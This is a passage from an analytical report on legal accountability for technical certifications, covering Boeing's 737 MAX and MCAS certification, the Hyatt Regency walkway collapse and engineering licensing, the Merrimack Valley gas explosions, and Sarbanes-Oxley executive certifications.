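Representatives also depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Individual designees are not fully independent of their employers either. Under part 183 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a designation ends when the designee leaves the employer who recommended them, so a company can end an engineer's power to certify by firing them. The FAA can also withdraw a designation for any reason it considers appropriate.

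### How the software changed

The MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines affected its handling in some extreme manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots worked out how to stop it.

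Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013 its employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. One of the authorized representatives approved the plan.

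This description was technically accurate, and Boeing sometimes told the FAA that MCAS was new, so a prosecutor would have found it hard to call the plan a lie. But the description was misleading, because MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than Speed Trim did and for a different purpose.

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A few hours after managers approved the change, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official to ask if Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

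The FAA was meanwhile handing more of the work to Boeing. It had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because of errors and let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft that March.

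### Who knew what

In November 2012 Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds, the time FAA guidance assumed. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures it expects to cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

An engineer asked the test pilots whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing chose a lower rating, which did not require MCAS to use a second sensor. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result. At least four authorized representatives wrote, reviewed, approved or received them, but neither the House Committee nor Boeing could find any record that the result reached the FAA.

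Other people at Boeing and the FAA held different parts of the story:

| Who | What they knew or did | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Teal, chief project engineer | Approved the redesign | That MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, and the ten-second result |
| Keith Leverkuhn, head of the MAX programme | Approved the redesign | The ten-second result, and that Forkner was asking the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual |
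| Forkner | Asked the FAA to remove it | Possibly the redesign; the committee could not establish whether anyone had told him |
| The FAA official who dealt with the manual | Agreed to remove it | The redesign |
| FAA staff at flight tests | Saw the redesigned MCAS working, according to Boeing | The ten-second result |

The entries for Teal and Leverkuhn are based on what they told the committee after the crashes, when both had reason to play down what they had known. If their accounts are right, a law against knowingly signing a false certificate would not have applied to either of them. Teal could truthfully have signed a statement that he knew of no single failure that might destroy the aircraft.

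Wilful blindness would not have helped a prosecutor either, because nothing in the committee's findings suggests that Teal avoided learning these things. He told the committee's staff that no engineers reported directly to him. He might well have been negligent, though. Boeing was asking him to approve a change that more than quadrupled how far the software could move the stabiliser, and a careful chief engineer would probably have asked what would happen if the software's sensor failed.

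Courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them, as a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do with a bank in United States v. Bank of New England (1987). This works only against a company, because a court cannot convict Teal by adding an engineer's knowledge to his own. Later courts have also been reluctant to find an intent to deceive by combining what individually honest people knew.

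Some engineers did see the danger. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another engineer asked if this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, although he wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Another wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. Those at a meeting that month decided no redesign was needed.

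These engineers had discussed a risk and wrongly dismissed it, not hidden a defect they knew about, so it would be hard to prove them reckless under the *Model Penal Code*.

Of the Boeing employees the committee describes, the representatives who handled the ten-second result were best placed to warn the FAA. According to the committee, they did not pass the result on because no rule specifically required them to. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS. Its draft report identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". If that was right, a signed statement that MCAS complied with the rules was true, and even strict liability for false certificates would not have applied. The law would have needed to require a different statement from the representatives, such as whether any test had ended in a catastrophic result.

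The FAA also missed chances to examine MCAS. The agency and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, none about MCAS. The international panel found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that were not talking to each other. In a 2015 email that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later cited, a Boeing employee wrote that FAA officials were "like dogs watching TV" at a presentation on the MAX.

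### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its certification unit about undue pressure. More than 520 took part, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee. Of the representatives who responded, 39% reported undue pressure, and 80% of those reported more than one instance. The causes they mentioned included heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from being both a representative of the FAA and an expert for Boeing.

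About a third of the unit responded, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey recorded what people perceived, so it can't show how many findings the pressure changed. But 39% of 520 is about 200 people, and Boeing relied on them to reject its own designs where necessary. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress in 2019 that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. That is only mildly reassuring, since a representative can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it.

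Earlier FAA investigations had found representatives promoting Boeing's interests when they should have been acting for the agency. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing's top two certification managers had to stop advocating for the company. The FAA opened further investigations into possible violations involving the unit in June 2019 and March 2020, according to a July 2020 letter from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

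### Forkner's trial and Boeing's settlements

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would eventually drop the charge if Boeing met the terms. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

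Forkner is the only person prosecutors have charged over the certification. They alleged that he learned about the redesign in November 2016, while using a simulator, and then hid it from the FAA officials deciding how much training pilots would need. That month he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. The judge dismissed two of the six counts before trial, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours.

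The jury gave no reasons, so the verdict does not settle what Forkner knew. His message shows how much the knowledge standard matters. If he had not heard about the redesign when he emailed the FAA in March 2016, his claim about when MCAS operated was an honest mistake, and prosecutors had to rely on what he did after November. Under a negligence standard, the jury would have faced the simpler question of whether a chief technical pilot should have checked with the engineers before making that claim.

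The case against Boeing lasted much longer. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, recounts most of it. In May 2024 the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal.

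In May 2025 the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. It could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

O'Connor granted the request on 6 November 2025, though FlightGlobal quotes him as saying that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The victims' families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. The appeals court held that prosecutors had consulted the families sufficiently about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. The families then asked all the court's judges to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

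Boeing admitted responsibility for a fraud, paid heavily and avoided a conviction, while the one employee who stood trial was acquitted. These outcomes are legally compatible. A company may accept an allegation because a settlement is cheaper than a trial, and its admission does not prove anything against an employee who denies the allegation.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For large airliners, it requires manufacturers to give the FAA "safety critical information", whether or not the agency has delegated the relevant findings. This includes:

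- how any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command works and how it can fail
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any poor handling that the manufacturer needs software to correct

MCAS fits the first and last items, and the ten-second result would probably fall under the second. Manufacturers must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter an earlier submission, so Boeing would have had to report the March 2016 redesign. The drug application form included no comparable duty to report the manipulated Zolgensma data.

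The penalties still depend on knowledge. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If someone acting for the manufacturer knowingly makes a false statement about the listed matters, the FAA can fine them and must revoke any airline transport pilot certificate they hold. Congress evidently had technical pilots like Forkner in mind. An engineer without such a certificate has less to lose, and one who fails to mention a test result has not made a false statement.

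It is also unclear how the word "knowingly" applies to a company like Boeing, where one group knew the test result and another decided what to send to the FAA. If courts combine what the two groups knew, the company is liable. If courts require that one person knew both the result and that the FAA had not received it, the penalty may seldom apply.

The Act also makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with the certification unit's work, and the FAA can fine the supervisor personally. Interference includes blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence a member improperly. This is easier to prove than the supervisor's actual intent. Interference also includes giving members other duties that conflict with their certification work, which covers the dual role that representatives complained about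 in 2016. They also complained about schedule pressure, but ordinary schedule pressure is probably not egregious enough to count.

Two other changes reduce how much depends on the representatives. The FAA must now approve new members of these units, and it may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as that pilots will react within four seconds.

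Boeing still has its delegated authority, with closer supervision. In February 2024 a panel of experts created by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. The FAA renewed the authorisation for three years in May 2025. In 2019 the FAA had begun inspecting each new MAX itself before issuing the certificate that allows it to fly, and in 2022 it took over the same job for the 787. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.

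### Would a chief executive's signature have helped?

Cary Coglianese and Sierra Blazer, of the University of Pennsylvania Law School, proposed a different remedy in *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). They wanted the chief executives of aircraft manufacturers to sign off on safety certifications and their companies' internal safety controls. Their model was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which chief executives certify company accounts and face prison for knowingly signing false ones.

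They argued that only lower-level engineers and managers had certified the MAX's safety, and that prosecuting such people would not change top executives' incentives. They responded to the objection that a chief executive cannot check hundreds of technical tests by noting that a chief executive cannot check every bookkeeping entry either. Muilenburg, who had two degrees in aeronautical subjects, was arguably better qualified to judge an aircraft than a set of accounts.

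Based on facts that emerged later, Muilenburg could probably have signed a certificate for the MAX honestly in March 2017. If the programme's two most senior managers did not know about the ten-second result, he probably didn't either. A penalty for knowingly making a false statement would not have applied to him, and a statement that the aircraft complied with FAA rules may even have been true.

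The signature could still have helped by making him ask questions. A chief executive who faces prison for a false statement is likely to demand signed assurances from the people below, and Teal might then have demanded them from the engineers. Whether this would have exposed the problem depends on how the request was worded. If asked to confirm that MCAS was safe, the engineers would probably have given the same mistaken reassurance they were giving each other in June 2016. They would have found it much harder to answer wrongly if asked for every simulator result that anyone had called catastrophic.

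The other half of the proposal, certifying the internal safety controls, looks stronger. Boeing's own survey was only four months old when the FAA approved the MAX. If Muilenburg had needed to certify that the company's representatives could work free of undue pressure, someone would have had to show him that 39% of respondents had experienced it, and he could not easily have signed after reading that. To ensure he saw the survey, the law would need to include a duty to inquire, because under a pure knowing standard he would have been safer not seeing it.

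A manufacturer obtains a type certificate once, whereas chief executives certify accounts every quarter. A quarterly safety certificate would have come due between the two crashes, when Boeing's leaders knew much more than they had when the plane was certified. Investigators had quickly identified MCAS as a major factor in the first crash. In December 2018 Ed Pierson, a retired manager from the MAX factory, wrote to Muilenburg asking to share what he knew about problems on the production line. The House Committee found no evidence that those problems contributed to either crash, but a chief executive about to certify the company's safety controls would have had a strong reason to listen to Pierson.

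In November 2018 Muilenburg approved a press release saying the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the laws that protect investors, an internal review had by then identified MCAS as a safety issue and Boeing had begun to redesign it. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the commission's case, without admitting or denying its findings. The commission had accused him only of negligence, so it did not need to show that he knew the statement was misleading.

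## The Hyatt Regency collapse: the licensed engineer's seal

American state laws require a licensed professional engineer to put a personal seal on the plans for most large buildings, bridges and dams, and a state board can revoke the licence if the work is bad enough. An engineer who designs a hotel's structure therefore usually risks losing a licence over it, whereas no engineer at Boeing had to take that risk for the whole design of the MAX.

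The best-known case followed the July 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, which killed 114 people. The engineers lost their licences largely because they had approved a steel connection without checking it, although nobody proved they knew the walkways were too weak.

### What the seal means

To get a licence, an engineer normally must have an accredited degree and four years of supervised experience, and must pass two exams. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. Missouri's statute made it the legal equivalent of a signature and made the engineer "personally responsible" for the contents of any document that carried it.

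An engineer who seals plans indicates that they prepared the plans or directed the people who did, and accepts responsibility for the result, but does not declare that the building is safe. An engineering board can therefore examine how well the engineer did the work, whereas a prosecutor in a case over a drug or aircraft certificate has to find a false statement and then show what the signatory knew.

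Engineers call the required degree of control "responsible charge". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, describes it as the control an engineer must keep over engineering decisions, whether they make them personally or supervise the people who do. A senior engineer can seal plans that a junior drew under their supervision, but cannot seal a stranger's finished design. Doing so was a misdemeanour in Missouri even if the design had no flaws.

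State boards commonly discipline engineers for incompetence, misconduct, dishonesty and some form of negligence. California's board can act on ordinary negligence, while Missouri's statute required gross negligence. The usual sanctions are a reprimand, a fine, probation, and suspension or loss of the licence. In a contested case, Missouri's board had to file a complaint with a separate Administrative Hearing Commission, which heard the evidence and decided whether there were grounds for discipline. The board then chose the sanction, and the engineer could appeal to the courts.

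### One rod or two

The hotel's fourth-floor walkway hung directly above its second-floor walkway, over a crowded lobby. Each walkway rested on three steel beams that ran across it. A rod passed through each end of each beam, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up. The original design used six long rods, each hanging from the ceiling and passing through both walkways. The builders instead used two sets of shorter rods, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beams and another from the fourth-floor beams to the second-floor beams.

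Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, worked out the loads for the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory. Kansas City's building code required the walkways to support their own weight and a dense crowd. For one span, the stretch between two supports, that meant about 16,500 pounds of walkway and 24,100 pounds of people, or 40,600 pounds in all. Each beam carried one span's worth, shared between its two ends, so the load at each end was:

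P = 40,600 ÷ 2 = 20,300 pounds

With one long rod, the nut under the second-floor beam holds up the second-floor walkway, a load of P. The nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway, also a load of P. Above the fourth-floor beam, the rod carries both loads, or 2P.

With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam. The nut under that beam now has to hold up both walkways:

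P + P = 2P = 40,600 pounds

The pull on the ceiling is the same either way. Imagine two people hanging from a rope, one above the other. If the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope carries no more than before, but the upper one's hands have to hold twice as much.

The investigators then built copies of the connection and loaded them until they failed. Their slightly more exact figure for the doubled load was 40,700 pounds. A connection designed to the code would also have had a margin of safety, so it should not have failed below 1.67 times the design load.

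| Each fourth-floor connection | One long rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load under the code | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Strength expected under the code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Estimated actual strength | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |

As built, the connections had about 27% of the expected strength and could barely hold up the empty walkways. On the night of the collapse, probably no more than 63 people were on the two walkways, and the most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 21,400 pounds.

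The original design also violated the building code, with about 60% of the expected strength, but Marshall and colleagues concluded that it would have held that night's load. The connection was too weak from the start, and a change then doubled the load on it. The same calculation could have exposed both errors.

### Who approved the drawings

Jack Gillum was president of G.C.E. International, the firm responsible for the hotel's structural engineering, and his seal was on the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, an engineer at the firm, ran the project under him. Havens Steel made the walkways. The Missouri Court of Appeals' opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how none of them caught the faulty connection.

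Duncan's drawings showed the connection as if its design were finished. He later testified that he had meant Havens to design it, but the drawings did not indicate this, and they lacked load figures that were in his preliminary sketches and that Havens would have needed. Havens reasonably assumed that the design was complete. The drawings carried Gillum's seal, although he had neither reviewed the relevant sheet nor made sure that anyone else had.

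Havens then ran into fabrication problems and asked to use two rods. Duncan agreed. When one of the architects asked whether the change was structurally sound, Duncan said it was, without having done the necessary calculations. He testified that he had done one of these calculations, but the firm had no record of it.

Havens next sent over its shop drawings, the detailed plans from which a fabricator cuts and welds the steel. A technician at G.C.E. checked the sizes and materials, and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one to two. Duncan replied that the two-rod arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of this kind of connection, but nobody did one. Duncan and Gillum approved the shop drawings, which also carried review stamps from the contractor and the architect.

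G.C.E. had one more chance to catch the error when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid the firm to recheck the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory", but it had checked only the roof steel.

### Why not checking was no defence

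The board filed its complaint in February 1984. The commission heard 27 days of evidence and wrote a 442-page decision against Duncan, Gillum and the firm. The board then revoked all three certificates, and the appeal court upheld the revocations in January 1988.

Missouri's legislature had not defined gross negligence. Some courts elsewhere treated it as an extreme case of ordinary carelessness, while others thought it different in kind because it involves indifference to one's obligations. The commission took the second view and required "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". Duncan and Gillum proposed a definition based on recklessness, but the Missouri Court of Appeals was not persuaded that it differed from the commission's. The court also saw no substantial difference between the commission's definition and recklessness in Missouri's criminal code.

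In practice, though, the commission's definition is easier to satisfy than the *Model Penal Code*'s, which requires that the person thought of the risk. Duncan may never have suspected that the connection was weak, but he knew that checking it was his job. The court reasoned that a structural engineer's duty exists because unsafe plans are likely to hurt people, so "indifference to the duty is indifference to the harm". An engineer who doesn't do the calculation therefore cannot argue in defense that there was no reason to worry about the result.

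The degree of danger mattered too, because carelessness that might be a slip on a harmless job can amount to conscious indifference when lives depend on the work. Duncan had never designed a system like these walkways, which weighed about 35 tons each, and one failed connection could bring down a whole walkway. The court also considered his conduct as a whole, so the board did not have to show that each mistake was grossly negligent by itself.

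Duncan's assurance to the architect was a separate ground for discipline. The commission found that he either knew it was false or did not know whether it was true, and the court held that either was enough. An honest belief that the design was probably fine would not have helped him, because he gave the assurance as an engineer without doing the engineering work needed to support it.

The engineers also argued that their profession customarily left the design of such connections to the steel fabricator. The court called this irrelevant, because a custom cannot override a statute. It also pointed out that Missouri exempted a fabricator's employees from licensing. If the licensed engineer could pass the design to them, the board might have no power over the people who did the work.

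Under the statute, an engineer who sealed any of a project's plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum attached no such statement. His better argument was that he couldn't accept responsibility for shop drawings that another company's staff had prepared, because he had no authority over those people. But he had more power than this suggests, since his firm could have refused to approve the drawings.

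The court held that his duty was "non-delegable". He could give the work to Duncan, but he remained answerable for it. The board could discipline him for Duncan's gross negligence as well as his own, and in that respect his liability was close to strict. If Michael Teal had sealed the MAX's design under a rule like this, it would have mattered much less that nobody told him MCAS used a single sensor. The board would have asked whether he or the engineers under him had been grossly negligent.

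Missouri's rule still does not cover ordinary negligence. In *Tendai v. Missouri State Board of Registration* (2005), a case about an obstetrician, the state's Supreme Court found evidence of negligence but not of gross negligence. The doctors' board could discipline only gross or repeated negligence. The legislature chose this limit, since the court in Duncan's case saw no constitutional obstacle to disciplining professionals for ordinary negligence.

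### Licences lost, but no convictions

No court convicted anyone of a crime over the collapse. The required state of mind does not obviously explain why the disciplinary and criminal outcomes differed, because the Missouri Court of Appeals thought the commission's definition of gross negligence matched criminal recklessness.

The burden of proof probably explains more of it. A prosecutor bringing a homicide charge would have had to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant's conduct caused the deaths. The board did not have to meet that standard or prove causation. Duncan and Gillum objected that one of their errors, specifying the wrong grade of steel for the rods, could not have caused the collapse because the rods did not break. The court replied that causation was irrelevant because they had failed in their duty by the time their design became part of the building,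 and the board could have disciplined them even if the walkways had never fallen.

Licensing lets a board act on a dangerous design before anyone is hurt, if it finds out in time. The board can also consider an engineer's general attitude, as the commission did when it looked at the false report about the atrium. The court threw out a separate finding of misconduct against Gillum over that report, because the board had not charged him with it, but still counted the report as evidence of how he approached his job.

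The court could accept much that a criminal court would not, because discipline under Missouri law is meant to protect the public rather than to punish. The sanction is limited accordingly. Revocation stopped the two men from practising in Missouri, but each state issues its own licences. The revocation also came years after the collapse, so the public had little protection from them in the meantime.

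### Engineers who need no licence

The exemption for a fabricator's employees is one example of the industrial exemption, under which many states let engineers who work for manufacturers or utilities design things without a licence, on the theory that the employer answers for the product. The exemption can cover work as dangerous as designing a hotel walkway.

On 13 September 2018 a crew working for Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast-iron gas main in the Merrimack Valley. The regulators, the valves that control gas pressure, opened or closed based on pressure readings from sensors on the old main. When the crew disconnected that main, its pressure fell, so the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into pipes meant for about half a pound per square inch. Explosions and fires damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent at least 21 to hospital.

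The engineer who drew up the plans had no licence and had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensor lines. He told investigators that he knew little about why the lines mattered. In the NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), investigators argued that a review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. They told Massachusetts to end its exemption for utilities.

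The NTSB's final report a year later makes the case for the seal look weaker. Two licensed engineers at the parent company, NiSource, had reviewed and approved the project. They did not seal the plans, because the law did not require it, and neither was in responsible charge. A construction leader who knew that the sensor lines had to move signed all three internal reviews without pointing out that the plans omitted this. The department that maintained the regulators took no part in the reviews. Since several people had already signed off, a seal would have helped only if it made one engineer take control of the design and ask that department what was missing.

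The investigators had also taken advice from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers and has long opposed the exemptions. The society spent several weeks discussing licensing with the agency's staff before the 2018 recommendation. Licensed engineers stand to gain work from the recommendation, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Within seven weeks, on 31 December 2018, Massachusetts enacted a law requiring a professional engineer's stamp on plans for gas work that "could pose a material risk to public safety", as quoted by ACEC MA, the state's association of engineering companies. The state's Department of Public Utilities decides which work qualifies. According to the American Public Gas Association, APGA (2019), the department began with a few "complex jobs" at investor-owned utilities, then proposed a longer list that would apply to every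 company distributing gas.

The NTSB also urged the other states with exemptions to end them for gas projects. It first counted 31 such states and later corrected the number to 34, including Missouri. NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reports that the agency wrote to governors asking for a reply within 90 days.

Virginia passed a law in April 2020 that only partly ended the exemption. According to NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020), someone must assess whether each gas project poses a material risk to the public, and a professional engineer must be in responsible charge of those that do. The gas industry accepted this compromise, which saves engineers from sealing thousands of routine jobs but makes the initial risk assessment crucial. The designer of the Merrimack Valley pipe replacement thought the project did not concern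 the department responsible for the pressure regulators. A utility that made the same mistake while assessing risk might never bring in the licensed engineer who could correct it.

### The software engineering exam

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The next year the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, came out against the idea. It thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable.

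Ten state boards wrote in support of a national exam for software engineers, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and the examiners planned a study of what software engineers do and need to know. The Texas board, the NSPE and two bodies representing electrical and computer engineers developed the exam, which candidates could first take in 2013.

Few people took the exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing exams, counted 81 candidates in five sittings, and 19 people registered for April 2018. Its rules require a review when an exam attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The council's board decided in February 2018 to drop the exam, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

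The council gave low candidate numbers as its reason, so its decision doesn't show that software practice was too unsettled to license. Most software engineers work for companies that do not need licensed staff, and few customers ask for sealed code, so a candidate had little to gain from passing. A law requiring a seal on medical device software, for example, might have drawn plenty of candidates whether or not experts agreed about good practice.

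Unsettled practice is a bigger problem when something goes wrong and a licensing board has to judge the engineer's work. Kansas City had a building code, and a calculation could show that the walkway connections did not meet it. Given the code and the licensing statute, the Missouri Court of Appeals saw no need for expert testimony about acceptable engineering practice. A few kinds of software, such as flight controls, also have detailed standards. For most software, and for AI if it has no settled standard of practice, a board would have to rely on experts who might disagree about what a careful engineer would have tested. The board could still discipline someone who reported a check that nobody had done, as G.C.E. did with the walkways.

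## Sarbanes-Oxley: chief executives certifying accounts and controls

The chief executive of an American public company must certify its accounts, which other people prepare, but needs no professional qualification to do so, unlike an engineer who seals plans. Congress imposed this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after huge accounting frauds at companies including the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, told the jury at his 2005 trial that he had left the accounting to others. The jury convicted him, but only after prosecutors persuaded it that he knew of the fraud or had deliberately avoided learning of it.

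The Act is the usual model for proposals to make executives certify something other than accounts, including the one for aircraft in The Regulatory Review and some for AI. The Justice Department borrowed from it in 2022, when it began asking the chief executives and chief compliance officers of companies that settle criminal cases to certify their compliance programmes. Dechert's *Measure Twice, Cut Once* points out that those certifications apply only to companies that have settled, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley covers every public company.

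An officer can lose money or be imprisoned under three parts of the Act, each with its own knowledge standard. In the last row, "restatement" means a company's correction of accounts it has already published.

| Provision | What triggers it | Officer's state of mind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | A false certification in a quarterly or annual report | Disputed; possibly negligence | Civil penalties, and possibly a ban from running public companies |
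| Section 906 | A false certification accompanying the same report | Knowing, with a higher maximum if also wilful | Up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if wilful |
| Section 304 | A restatement resulting from misconduct | None required | Repayment of a year's bonuses and share profits |

### How section 302 attacks ignorance

The chief executive and the chief financial officer must both sign the section 302 certification. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, they certify that:

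- they have reviewed the report
- as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission
- as far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's finances
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and designed them so that material information reaches them
- they evaluated those controls within the past 90 days and have reported what they concluded
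- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving management or staff who matter to the controls, however small

Internal controls are the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve each large payment.

The two statements about the accounts are limited to what the officer knows, like the certification on the drug application form. The statements about reviewing the report and evaluating the controls have no such limit and describe the officers' own actions. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging that a chief executive signed a filing and its certification without reading either. If the allegation was true, he lied about his own conduct, regardless of what he knew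 about the accounts.

The statement about designing controls is more unusual, because it makes officers responsible for the channels through which bad news reaches them. A chief executive who has told the sales division not to report cancelled orders to head office cannot truthfully sign it. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn observes in *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) that officers therefore find it hard to deny knowing what their company publishes.

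Officers can still be honestly unaware of false entries, because they evaluate the controls rather than the ledger, and good controls can fail if enough people lie. The statute also doesn't specify how thorough the evaluation must be. A brief review of a consultant's slides might count, but an officer who did no evaluation would be in trouble. In 2014, according to World Services Group, the SEC alleged that the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI, a computer equipment company, had falsely certified that they had evaluated its controls.

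Section 404 also requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting in a public report each year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give an opinion on the controls too. Management cannot call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, which is a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go uncaught. Section 404 requires no separate personal signature, but the officers' section 302 certification covers the annual report in which the assessment appears.

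Lawyers disagree about whether a careless officer violates section 302. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) argues that the section and the SEC rule implementing it cover negligence. In a 2016 concurring opinion, Judge Carlos Bea thought they require more than negligence. The answer may reasonably depend on what the officer certifies. An officer who writes that the accounts are right as far as she knows is telling the truth if she knows of no error, however careless she was. But if she certifies that her controls bring her the important facts, and they plainly don't, her statement is false even if she never noticed, and negligence is a natural standard for judging it.

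### The criminal certificate

Section 906 requires a second statement from the same two officers, certifying that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. This statement omits the words "based on the officer's knowledge", but the penalties in Title 18 of the U.S. Code apply only to an officer who certifies "knowing" that the report falls short. The maximum is ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so "willfully".

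Both levels therefore require knowledge, and the statute does not explain what wilfulness adds. If wilfulness means the same as in section 1001, the general offence of lying to the government, the officer must also have known that signing was unlawful. An officer who knew the accounts were false but thought it was legal to certify them would then face only the lower maximum penalty. Few chief executives could convincingly claim to have thought so, because the certificate's main purpose is to expose them to prosecution.

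The section also has a gap, because its title refers to the "failure" of officers to certify but the penalties cover only false certification. An officer with doubts might decide it was safest to file nothing. Joe Biden, then a senator, asked the Justice Department about this. According to *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Biden, 2003), the department replied in December 2002 that it could prosecute officers who failed to certify under existing criminal provisions. A sign-off law needs some way to deal with officers who don't sign. A company cannot sell a drug or an aircraft without the paperwork, but a public company goes on trading while its accounts are late.

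### Repaying bonuses without fault

Section 304 applies when a company has to restate its accounts "as a result of misconduct". The chief executive and finance chief must repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts, plus any profit from selling its shares in that period. The section does not specify whose misconduct.

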